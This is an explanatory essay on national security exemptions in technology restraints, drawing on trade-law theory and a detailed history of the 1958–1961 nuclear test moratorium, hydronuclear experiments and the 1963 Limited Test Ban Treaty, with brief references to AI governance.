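# National security carve-outs in technology restraint, from nuclear test bans to AI safety commitments

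## What is a national security carve-out, and how could it help or harm a restraint?

A national security carve-out, or exemption, is a part of a restraint that exempts military, intelligence or other defence work. A restraint is any rule, treaty, moratorium (a temporary halt, usually voluntary) or voluntary promise that limits the development, testing, transfer or use of a technology. Governments, scientists and companies have often adopted restraints on technologies that worried them. Restraints on nuclear tests, germs, sensitive exports and artificial intelligence (AI) have all had carve-outs.

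Most of the technology these restraints cover is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for a bomb. A rule that separates civilian from military work may therefore treat two customers of the same machine differently, and whoever drafts it has to decide how it applies when one of them is an army.

### Five forms

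Some carve-outs are written explicitly into the text. Others exist because of how a term is defined, because an official has discretion, or because nobody raised the subject.

| Form | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion | Defence work falls outside the rule altogether | The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes |
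| Threshold carve-out | Activity below a stated size or effect does not count as the restrained activity | During the 1958–1961 halt in nuclear testing, American weapons laboratories ran experiments with nuclear yields so tiny that their government did not call them tests |
| Purpose exemption | An otherwise banned activity becomes lawful when its aim is defensive or protective | The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention lets states keep germs and toxins for protective work |
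| Waiver | An official gives permission case by case on national security grounds | When the US government paused funding in 2014 for some gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties), an agency head could still approve a project as urgently necessary for national security |
| Silence | Nobody asks whether the rule covers defence | In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months, and did not mention military laboratories |

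The forms differ in how much an outsider can check. A threshold is a number, so good enough instruments can measure against it. A purpose exemption depends on intent, which no instrument can measure, since the same vial of anthrax can serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme. A waiver carries an official's signature, so somebody can later ask that official for reasons, whereas under a scope exclusion nobody ever has to give any. Silence is the least stable of the five, because each side can assume its preferred reading of the rule until a case comes up.

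A single restraint can combine several forms of carve-out. An exemption can also apply to a country rather than an activity. For example, nuclear suppliers require far less of the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers than of other countries.

### Two claims about what exemptions do

Critics of carve-outs usually argue that the exemption lets the dangerous activity continue and so leaves the restraint without substance (the hollowing claim). Defenders argue that without the exemption there would have been no restraint, or a narrower one (the enabling claim). Both claims are hard to settle because they depend on what would have happened without the exemption, but four kinds of evidence are relevant.

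The negotiating record is the first place to check whether an exemption made an agreement possible. That claim looks strong if a government whose signature mattered refused a draft without the exemption and then signed the version with it. It looks weak if nobody with the power to block the deal asked for the exemption, or if the holdouts had already decided to sign. Threats made during a negotiation are weak evidence by themselves, since a government that would accept the stricter text has good reason to pretend it wouldn't.

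It also matters how activity in the exempt sector changes after the restraint takes effect. If military work continues at its old pace while civilian work stops, the restraint has had some effect, though less than its title suggests. If military work grows, that supports the claim that the carve-out hollows out the restraint, but only if the growth exceeds what the defence ministry had planned anyway.

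Displacement occurs when restrained work moves into the exempt sector, with the same project, staff or money reappearing on the military side. An exempt sector can grow without displacement, because of a war or a new rival, and it can absorb displaced projects while its total budget shrinks. A historian therefore has to follow particular people and programmes to show displacement.

The last kind of evidence is how the exemption changed over time. Some exemptions narrow as governments that accepted a partial rule find that they can live with a fuller one. Others widen as more agencies learn to describe their work as national security. When a first agreement depended on a carve-out, the case supports the claim that carve-outs enable restraint much better if the carve-out later shrank than if it grew to cover most of what the agreement restricted.

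The two claims can both be partly true. An exemption may have been necessary to reach an agreement, and the agreement may still have achieved very little. Anyone who defends a carve-out by showing that the treaty would have failed without it also has to show that the treaty changed what people did.

### Why a way out can bring governments in

The best-developed argument for building exits into agreements comes from trade. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, asked why nearly all trade agreements include escape clauses, which let a country suspend a promise without breaking the agreement. Their explanation is domestic uncertainty. A government that agrees to cut tariffs does not know which industry will collapse in five years, or how strongly that industry will object.

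In the model, two countries first bargain over a penalty for using the escape clause. They then play a repeated game in which each is better off if both keep tariffs low, but each is tempted to raise its own. In every round, an unpredictable shock changes the political pressure for protection. Both countries cooperate when the shock is small. When it is large, a government with an escape clause pays the penalty, protects its industry for a while and then resumes cooperating, whereas a government without one breaks the agreement and cooperation ends.

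Whether the clause helps or harms an agreement depends on the size of the penalty for using it. If the penalty is too high, nobody uses the clause, and the first severe shock destroys the agreement. But governments will use the clause constantly if the penalty is too low, and the agreement will enforce little. Rosendorff and Milner cite postwar trade rules, which required a country using the formal escape clause to compensate the exporters it hurt. Governments invoked that clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but used anti-dumping duties, which required no compensation, more than two thousand times from 1970 on.

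Escape clauses also make the initial agreement easier to reach. If a deal will bind for decades, each side fights hard over every term. A government that knows it can temporarily get out of a term has less reason to fight over it.

Among defence exemptions, a waiver is quite like an escape clause because it is occasional and, if the rules demand published reasons, somewhat burdensome to use. A scope exclusion, by contrast, is permanent, applies in calm years as well as in emergencies, and imposes no burden when used. By the model's logic, an exit without any burden makes an agreement ineffective. Rosendorff and Milner also observed that arms control treaties rarely contain temporary escape clauses. They suggested that unexpected domestic pressure matters less in arms control, partly because the military may take part in the negotiations and shape the terms directly. If so, the armed forces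 get their flexibility when the text is written, and one would expect to find standing exemptions in the treaty itself.

### Who decides when security is at stake?

The best-known general model of a security exemption is also in trade law. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty whose rules the World Trade Organization (WTO) now administers, lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to the materials of nuclear weapons, relate to the arms trade or supplies for a military establishment, or be taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations".

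The words "which it considers" left it unclear whether a member can also decide for itself that there is an emergency. American negotiators argued in 1947 over whether a country should be able to escape any obligation simply by invoking its security. No WTO panel ruled on the question until Ukraine complained about Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia. Russia replied that invoking Article XXI put the restrictions beyond review. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, agreed that no panel could judge such a matter.

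The WTO panel in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) disagreed. It reasoned that the three circumstances are meant to limit a member's discretion, which they could not do if the member alone decided whether they applied. Whether a war or emergency exists is a fact that outsiders can check. Armed conflict qualifies, as does a serious crisis that could lead to it, but ordinary political or economic disputes do not. Russia still won, because the panel found that relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 met the test.

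Both claims about carve-outs appear in the panel's reasoning. It described the treaty's exceptions as flexibility that had seemed necessary for "the widest possible acceptance" of the agreement, which closely matches the claim that carve-outs enable agreement. It also warned that letting obligations depend on a member's mere will would ruin the predictability the agreement was meant to provide. It found that members had mostly invoked the war-or-emergency clause over armed conflict or acute crises, not as disguised protectionism. So for some seventy years, a loosely worded exemption did not undermine the rule. But this restraint was voluntary, and members could abandon it more easily than they could amend the treaty. A paper from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade, describes the pessimistic case as a "black hole" in which the exceptions become the rules.

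According to *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, an article by lawyers at Akin Gump, most WTO members and every panel that considered the question have rejected the American view. The United States still holds it, and in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) it asked the other members to adopt a binding interpretation of Article XXI. Under the wording quoted in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), each member would decide for itself whether its action is necessary and whether the required circumstances exist. A panel would only record that the member had invoked the exception.

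An earlier American paper, from December 2024, also put the security judgment beyond review, but it let a country that lost trade bring a claim to restore the balance of benefits without accusing anyone of breaking a rule. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog asked whether that remedy was still available. In Rosendorff and Milner's terms, the answer makes a large difference, because governments will often use an exception that nobody can review and that requires no compensation. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) reported that the WTO's ministerial conference closed on 30 March 2026 with no agreement on reform.

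### Why a good compliance record proves little

A restraint with a generous defence exemption might not be a success even if nobody has broken it in twenty years, for reasons explained in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996).

Downs and colleagues were answering scholars who had noticed that states mostly obey their treaties even though violators are rarely punished, and who had concluded that punishment does not matter much. They compared this reasoning to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Her district has cut rehearsals by three quarters, but its orchestras make no more mistakes than neighboring ones, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She has not checked whether the orchestras switched to easier pieces because they had less practice.

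States tend to choose treaties they can keep, so the measure that matters is what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, or how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. Deeper commitments are more tempting to break, so they need heavier enforcement, and governments unwilling to enforce them will settle for shallow ones.

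The arms control record up to the late 1980s fits this fairly well. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. The second, in 1979, allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Both governments could comply while doing roughly what they had planned.

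A defence exemption makes this problem worse. It removes the obligations that a government would be most tempted to break, so the rest are easy to keep and the compliance record will look good. Judging a carve-out therefore requires comparing what laboratories, armies and companies do under the agreement with what they would have done anyway. A shallow agreement can still be a useful start, and Downs and colleagues accept that trade rules grew deeper over the decades, though enforcement grew along with them.

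### Secrets, inspectors and look-alike technologies

Military exemptions arise from resistance to inspection as well as from the desire for weapons. Restraints need verification, the means by which each party checks that the others are complying, and militaries do not like to admit outside inspectors.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that an arms control deal has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must reveal enough that cheating would probably be detected, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where the gates are. If any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also make the state too vulnerable, no deal is possible, even if both sides would gain from one.

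Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which the United States took as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s avoided this conflict between inspection and security because nobody can hide a battleship under construction, so spies and newspapers could monitor compliance. Negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles avoided it by limiting access to one production plant, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

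A carve-out is a cruder solution to the same problem. Exempting military sites from inspection removes the security objection, but also any assurance about what happens inside them. The exempt sites are the obvious place for a government to cheat. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence policy, applies the same reasoning to verifying AI agreements. It also cautions that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting a rough balance, and that a race whose winner might keep a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis.

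Technologies are dual use to different degrees, and two properties affect how easily they can be limited. The first is how easily an observer can tell military work from civilian work. The second is how widely the technology has spread through armies and economies, since inspecting something used everywhere also reveals much about the rest of a country's military and economy. Long-range missiles are distinctive and have few uses, so they have been comparatively easy to limit. Peaceful and military nuclear work are hard to tell apart because they use the same plants until almost the last steps, but nuclear technology has few uses, and states have accepted close inspection of civilian sites.

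Restraint is hardest when a technology looks the same in military and civilian use and is widespread. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans regarded the Shuttle as a civilian vehicle but could not find a way of proving this that was acceptable to them. The talks failed. Cyber weapons and drones belong in this group, and AI very probably does too.

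People can see where a carve-out for military work ends when that work looks different from civilian work. If the two look the same, a laboratory may be able to qualify for the exemption by naming a different customer.

### A worked example

A little arithmetic shows how the two claims can pull against each other. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real case. Let participation be the share of the world's risky activity that takes place among those who join the restraint. Let the share covered be the part of their activity that the rule reaches. Let displacement be the fraction of that covered activity which moves into the exempt sector when it should have stopped. Then:

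Share of risky activity stopped = participation × share covered × (1 − displacement)

In one hypothetical case, only the more cautious governments accept a strict rule with no exemption. They account for 30 percent of the activity, and the rule stops everything they do, so it stops 30 percent of the total (0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.30).

Suppose that, with a defence exemption, governments responsible for 90 percent of the activity join. The rule covers 60 percent of what they do, and a fifth of that covered work moves into the exempt category. The rule then stops about 43 percent of all activity (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.43), which is more than the strict rule stops.

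The exempted rule keeps that advantage only while displacement stays low. Without any displacement, it would stop 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the activity. It matches the strict rule when 0.54 × (1 − displacement) = 0.30, at a displacement of about 0.44, and above that it stops less than the strict rule. The result is just as sensitive to participation. If the exemption attracts governments with only 60 percent of the activity, the total is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.29, slightly below the strict rule's 0.30.

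The largest of the formula's many simplifications is that it counts all activity as equally dangerous, though exempt work may be the most dangerous part. If a unit of exempt work is three times as dangerous as a unit of covered work, the exempt 40 percent of activity carries two thirds of the danger. The rule with the exemption then reaches only the remaining third, and the share of danger it stops is 0.9 × 0.33 × 0.8 = 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the strict rule. With these numbers, the strict rule stops more danger once exempt work is a little more than twice as dangerous as covered work.

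The example also favours the strict rule by assuming that no work moves to the countries that stayed out. It favours the exemption by attributing all the extra participation to it, when some governments might have joined anyway. It covers a single point in time, so it cannot show an exemption narrowing or spreading. The formula also treats work that moves into a classified programme the same as work that continues in the open, even though outsiders can no longer see the classified work.

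## What did the weapons laboratories do during the 1958–1961 nuclear test moratorium?

From early November 1958 until the end of August 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded no nuclear weapons. During the second half of that period, scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory set off high explosives around small amounts of plutonium or uranium underground in New Mexico. The US government had secretly decided that these experiments were not nuclear tests.

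Fear of fallout had made testing unpopular around the world. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric explosions by the three countries between 1953 and 1958. President Eisenhower was interested in stopping, partly because he thought other countries saw Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (the civilian agency that built American nuclear weapons), and senior Pentagon officials opposed a halt because they believed the United States needed tests to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. Edward Teller, the physicist who directed the second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, also opposed it.

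In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing unilaterally, which put Washington under pressure to do the same. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and nine in ten underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union and Britain did too, while all three negotiated a permanent ban.

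The moratorium was a loose arrangement. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, accepted the date for talks but not the moratorium, and Soviet tests went on until 3 November, according to the foreword to Ogle (1985), *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*. None of the 170 planned control posts had been built. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower let the American pledge lapse and promised only to give notice before resuming. Khrushchev answered that the Soviet Union would not test unless the West did. The three governments had not agreed how small an explosion could be and still count as a test.

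### What the halt stopped

William Ogle, who led the test division at Los Alamos, describes in his history a rush to test before the moratorium began. The laboratories had planned about eleven shots in Nevada for the autumn of 1958 but fired 37 between 12 September and 30 October. One more device was still hanging from its balloon at midnight on the last day. General Starbird, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's military division, cancelled the shot because the Geneva talks were due to open a few hours later.

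After that, the American testing organisation fell apart quickly. The Air Force's special weapons centre shrank from roughly a thousand people to 14 by 1961. A military staff of about 60, which had handled the logistics of the Pacific tests for years, disbanded in the summer of 1959. The Secretary of Defense ordered all test preparations to end from January 1960. For the United States, this was a deep restraint in Downs and colleagues' sense.

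The laboratories looked for work that the moratorium might allow. Livermore promoted Plowshare, a programme to use nuclear explosions for digging harbours and extracting oil. Ogle thought its main attraction, for his purposes, was that it might keep the design of nuclear explosives going during a halt. But John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss, saw that any competent weapons scientist could tell from the instruments whether a shot was for Plowshare or for weapons. Livermore also moved many people into planning underground shots for research on earthquake detectors, while Los Alamos moved its testers to work on nuclear rocket engines.

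The laboratories shifted staff and money to Plowshare and the detection programme, but neither carried out a nuclear explosion before the moratorium ended.

### A fault in the stockpile

Los Alamos conducted the experiments because of a safety problem. In a fission weapon, chemical high explosive squeezes plutonium or enriched uranium until a chain reaction starts. Most early weapons kept the nuclear material apart from the explosive until shortly before use, so a crash or a fire could not cause a nuclear explosion. The smaller weapons of the late 1950s kept them together permanently. If a bullet or a hard fall set off the explosive at a single point, it might also cause a nuclear explosion. A weapon is "one-point safe" if such an accident would release no significant nuclear energy.

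The computers of the time could not establish whether a design was safe, so the laboratories set off the explosive at one point in a real device and measured what happened. If the design was unsafe, the nuclear energy released could equal that of tons of high explosive. According to *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), Los Alamos's own account of the episode, more than a third of the 29 tests the laboratory made of the new designs in its 1955, 1956 and 1957 series were safety tests.

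A hydronuclear experiment answers much the same question with far less energy. Scientists fire the explosive around too little plutonium or uranium for a real nuclear explosion, and they measure the slight chain reaction, if there is one. ("Hydro" refers to the metal, which behaves like a fluid under the pressure.)

Letters quoted by Ogle show that Teller and Starbird discussed such experiments before the moratorium began, although no policy was settled. Thorn and Westervelt write that nobody discussed them when it began and that no policy existed. On 29 August 1958, a week after Eisenhower's offer, Teller asked Starbird to treat any experiment as permitted if its nuclear energy did not exceed that of the high explosive. He also wanted permission for explosions of up to at least 100 tons, arguing that nobody could detect them. Starbird agreed that one-point safety shots were not tests, provided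 the President approved and the release stayed within a few pounds, but he thought it would be politically unacceptable to announce that 100-ton explosions were legal.

The objection came from Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, who wrote in October 1958 that a safety shot with any nuclear yield would violate the spirit of the moratorium. He argued that policing would be practically impossible because instruments could not distinguish such a shot from any other explosion. He added that if a moratorium was worth having, the "trivial addition" of a safety programme would not change the balance. He also suggested keeping quiet about experiments that produced no nuclear yield, since the laboratory meant to pursue those anyway. Westervelt should have known about this exchange, since he was one of the four editors who prepared Ogle's book for publication.

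Eight months later Bradbury had a reason to reconsider. With no tests to run, the designers had gone back to puzzling results from the last series, and in June 1959 two of them reported that a weapon's safety seemed to depend heavily on where the detonation began. A design could pass a test in which the detonation started at one point and still be dangerous if it started at another. The finding cast doubt on four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958. The armed forces halted some production and severely limited how crews could handle the weapons.

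### Thirty-five experiments

Redesigning the weapons appeared to require nuclear tests, and adding mechanical safety devices was undesirable and in some important cases unworkable. On 26 August 1959, Los Alamos instead proposed a series of firings that would begin with too little nuclear material for any reaction, add a little more each time, and stop below an agreed limit. Bradbury's condition was that his people be confident that the work was "honest and consistent with established national policy" and that the President understood its full implications, whether or not he announced it.

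Eisenhower approved in September. He would make no announcement, but his officials were to prepare one in case they needed it. In December McCone told him that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than one pound of high explosive. On 29 December Eisenhower said publicly that the United States would continue weapons research, including "laboratory-type experiments". That phrase covered the work, though hardly anyone could have guessed what it meant. Bradbury was told in a message dated 31 December that this type of experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium.

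Los Alamos fired the first experiment at a remote site on 12 January 1960, and eight more by 11 February. In a second series, which ended on 15 March, the detonation started at a different point. The team then moved to another weapon, and by 1 April it had answered the most urgent safety questions. The largest energy release up to then was about a thousandth of a pound.

The laboratories later ran experiments for other purposes. One set of firings gathered data that designers needed for their calculations on how the nuclear metals behave under extreme pressure. Another examined a weapon about to enter production, with discouraging results. The largest release, four tenths of a pound, came in June 1961 from a "criticality experiment" on a modified weapon design. Unlike a safety experiment, which checks that an accident will not cause a nuclear explosion, a criticality experiment helps to show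 that the weapon will explode when intended.

Los Alamos fired 35 experiments, and Livermore fired a smaller number in Nevada. Even the one-pound limit was about one ten-millionth of the five kilotons at which the Geneva scientists had hoped to detect underground explosions. Hardly anyone outside Los Alamos noticed the experiments until Eisenhower's science adviser published his diary (Kistiakowsky 1976, *The Private Diary of President Eisenhower's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*). Herbert Scoville, a well-informed opponent of nuclear testing, then defended them in a review, saying they were not bomb tests because they had no nuclear yield, though Thorn and Westervelt point out that some did. No government had officially defined a nuclear explosion, and the question of what counted as one came up again under President Carter and in the 1990s.

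### A safety repair or a secret redefinition?

The safety case for the experiments is strong for at least one weapon. They showed that it needed changing, and Los Alamos refitted the stockpile with a safer version. Some years later an American B-52 bomber crashed near the Spanish village of Palomares. High explosive in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that without the refit, a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely. They don't give the probability itself, so the size of the danger is unclear. If the refitted weapon just met the later American standard of one chance in a million, a thousandfold increase would mean a chance of about one in a thousand.

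But Los Alamos could refit that weapon only because it happened to have tested the safer version at full power before the moratorium. The experiments pointed to a safe design for the weapon about to enter production, but nobody knew how powerful its explosion would be, so the weapon had to wait until full testing resumed.

Thorn and Westervelt conclude that a country relying on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble during a test ban. Both were weapons scientists writing soon after the Reagan administration had rejected a Soviet proposal for a new moratorium. Their own chronology supports at least as well the conclusion that a pause in testing can help designers find problems. The fault was already in the weapons when the tests stopped, and the last test series had not revealed it. The designers found it when the pause gave them time to study old data.

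The ruling is open to criticism because the same government that had promised not to test secretly decided what counted as a test. At the time, its diplomats in Geneva were demanding inspectors on Soviet soil because they did not trust Soviet promises. If American intelligence had discovered Soviet scientists firing explosive around plutonium underground, American officials would very probably have called it cheating. Bradbury asked that the President know exactly what he was approving, which suggests that Bradbury could imagine how it would look.

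The programme's expansion beyond safety also counts against the exemption. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, argue that the June 1961 shot was probably for the W-54, a small battlefield warhead that had entered production that April. They infer this from the timing and the description, because the weapon's identity is still secret. They worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and wanted a new treaty to ban such experiments, so they had a case to make too. But even on the laboratory's own account, a programme that Eisenhower approved for safety was also collecting design data within months. The purposes of Livermore's shots were still classified when Cochran and Paine wrote.

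The drift was limited, though, and a few dozen experiments with nuclear yields below one pound did not replace the suspended test programme. Thorn and Westervelt say that hydronuclear experiments can contribute almost nothing to designing the compact new weapons that the United States most wanted, because the important reactions begin only after much more energy has been released. Their claim is easier to trust because they were arguing that the exemption was inadequate, not defending it.

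Eisenhower made his offer before Teller asked for anything, so the exemption did not bring about the moratorium, though it may have helped to preserve it. By the autumn of 1959 four types of weapon were under suspicion, and without some way of examining them the Pentagon would have had its best argument yet for testing again. But Thorn and Westervelt do not report that anyone made the experiments a condition of continuing the moratorium. Bradbury, who proposed the experiments, thought a moratorium might be good for the country, while Teller and the Pentagon kept pressing for tests after the experiments began.

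### The Soviet Union and the end of the moratorium

The Soviet Union made a similar distinction between small experiments and nuclear tests. Khalturin's *Nuclear Testing at Novaya Zemlya* reports 89 Soviet hydronuclear experiments before 1990, most of them on the surface. Official Russian lists of nuclear tests leave out any experiment that released less energy than a ton of explosive. That threshold is about two thousand times the Los Alamos limit, but most of the experiments released less than a tenth of a ton. A Russian weapons scientist told Cochran and Paine that 30 to 40 of about a hundred small Soviet experiments were for safety and the rest were for data on nuclear materials. The published counts do not give dates, so they do not show whether any of the experiments took place during the moratorium.

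Meanwhile, negotiators in Geneva were discussing a much larger exemption. In February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty that would ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and at those high altitudes where the parties could agree on controls, but would ban underground tests only above a seismic magnitude of 4.75. American experts thought this corresponded to about 20 kilotons, more than the Hiroshima bomb. Soviet experts, using the Geneva scientists' figures, put it at about five kilotons, so the two sides could have agreed on the threshold and still disagreed by a factor of four about the largest explosion it allowed.

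The Soviet Union replied in March that it would accept the threshold if everyone also stopped smaller underground tests for a time. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed, provided this extra moratorium had a fixed length and other issues, including inspection, were settled first. The leaders planned to discuss the remaining questions at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the chance of a deal.

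On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing. It fired 45 shots in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton (a thousand kilotons), including the largest bomb ever exploded. A series on that scale takes long preparation, and President Kennedy complained that the Soviets had been getting ready while they were negotiating. To explain the resumption, Burr and Montford point to pressure on Khrushchev from his own military and to the unfolding crisis over West Berlin.

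The American experiments almost certainly had no part in this decision. They were secret, and if Soviet spies knew about them, Moscow did not use them for propaganda, as it easily could have. The Soviet government was also not waiting for a technical breach. When France, a Western power outside the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, the test arguably released Khrushchev from his promise not to test unless the West did, but he waited another eighteen months.

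The moratorium also did not cover preparations for testing, and this was the omission that hurt the United States. The Soviet Union could prepare for a huge series without breaking any promise. The United States could prepare too, and on paper it had a readiness programme, but it had let most of its test organisation go. Assembling a team for the hydronuclear work had restored some of the lost skill at Los Alamos. Kennedy was able to resume underground tests within about two weeks, but American atmospheric tests did not resume until the spring of 1962.

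## What did exempting some nuclear tests buy after 1963, and at what cost?

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It still allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris left the testing country's territory, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The two superpowers continued testing underground for almost three decades.

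### Why underground tests stayed legal

All three governments had been negotiating a ban on every kind of nuclear test. The obstacle was that a small underground explosion was hard to tell from an earthquake. American officials did not think instruments alone could distinguish them, so they wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union.

The two sides then haggled over the number of visits, as Burr and Montford describe. In the early 1960s the Americans usually asked for 20 a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors. The Soviets usually offered three, then none in late 1961, then two or three again at the end of 1962. Kennedy was willing to accept six or even five. The remaining gap was small, but Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies, and he wrote in his memoirs that they would have found his country "in a relatively weak position".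 Coe and Vaynman's account of why arms control is rare fits this case well, since the visits that could expose a hidden test could also expose Soviet weakness.

Part of the American demand for inspections rested on a mistake. After a series of underground tests in 1958, Air Force analysts reported that far more small Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions than the Geneva scientists had assumed, so more inspections would be needed. The analysts had greatly overestimated how often such earthquakes happened, but their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

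Exempting underground tests removed the need for inspectors. John McCone of the Atomic Energy Commission had pressed for the exemption early in 1959, but Secretary of State Dulles told him it was politically impossible. Macmillan objected that permitting any tests would give a loophole to countries that wanted a bomb. Eisenhower still offered a ban on atmospheric tests that April. Khrushchev rejected it and kept rejecting a limited ban until the late spring of 1963. In Moscow that July, negotiators tried again for a full ban, failed again over monitoring, and settled for banning tests in the three environments they could monitor. This account comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a 2009 study for members of Congress.

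Kennedy still had to win two thirds of the Senate, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, could have stopped him by testifying against the treaty. In April they had argued that superiority over the Soviet Union required tests "in all environments". They now named four conditions for their support. They called these "safeguards", a word that here has nothing to do with nuclear inspection:

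1. "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests, to improve American weapons in every area of military importance
2. modern weapons laboratories, with research programmes that would attract and keep good scientists
3. facilities ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, if national security required it or the Soviet Union abandoned the treaty
4. better means of detecting violations and of following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

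In a letter of 10 September, Kennedy gave the Senate's two party leaders "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" that included all four. The letter helped win over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, and the Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

This negotiating record supports the claim that the exemption made the treaty possible about as strongly as such a record can. Khrushchev refused a full ban with the inspections Washington wanted, but signed a partial ban without them. The Joint Chiefs wanted the same exemption for a different reason, and they could probably have blocked the treaty. Kennedy gave them the exemption and also promised that the exempt testing would continue aggressively. He may have conceded more than he needed to, since the treaty passed with 14 votes to spare, though some senators voted for it because of his concessions.

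### Cleaner air, busier test sites

Norris and Cochran (1994), in *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992*, counted 1,051 American tests, three fewer than the later official total. Their figures divide at the signing of the treaty like this:

| American tests | July 1945 to 5 August 1963 | After 5 August 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| In the atmosphere or under water | 215 | 0 |
| Underground | 116 | 720 |
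| Share underground | 35 percent | 100 percent |
| Average per year | 18 | 25 |

The earlier average is low because it includes the moratorium. Without those years, the average is about 22 tests a year, so the pace was slightly faster after the treaty than before. The busiest year was 1962, with 98 tests, because the laboratories expected a ban and hurried to finish their tests first. Testing then gradually slowed, averaging 23 tests a year in the 1970s and 17 in the 1980s. The Soviet Union carried out 715 tests in all, roughly 220 before the treaty and nearly 500 after it.

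The treaty largely achieved its preamble's aim of ending "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances", quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016). Of the 180 megatons the United States tested in total, about 141 were exploded in the atmosphere, almost all between 1952 and 1962. It held no atmospheric tests after that, and the Soviet Union and Britain also stopped. France and China refused to sign and carried out about 73 atmospheric tests between them by 1980, less than a third of the number the three signatories had carried out in the six years up to 1958. Ending most of the fallout mattered a great deal. Burr and Montford cite a tentative American estimate from 2001 that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

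The Chiefs' third condition, that the equipment for atmospheric tests be kept ready, suggests that the treaty did more than record a decision already made, even though the last American atmospheric test took place in November 1962, nine months before the signing. President Ford reduced this readiness to a "basic capability" in 1976, partly to save money, and in 1993 Congress forbade spending anything on it.

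Weapons development hardly suffered, because designers could still learn a lot from underground tests. Nobody had been sure of this in 1963, and the exemption proved more valuable to the armed forces than they had known when they bargained for it. Carl Walske, who handled atomic energy for the Secretary of Defense, said in 1971 that without the tests since 1963, the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles might have been a fraction as effective against defended targets. Walske was defending a test programme, but the treaty's critics would have agreed with him on this point.

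Almost all testing therefore moved underground, where it was exempt, and the same laboratories carried it out. Most restraints would fail after a shift that large, but this one still worked because the harm that frightened the public depended on where a bomb went off. A well-sealed shaft kept the debris in, though sealing one took skill. In *Bridging Divider* (Grant, 2021), Los Alamos physicist Wendee Brunish describes a containment programme that officially started in 1970 and aimed to stop any radiation from escaping. She says it succeeded for more than 20 years.

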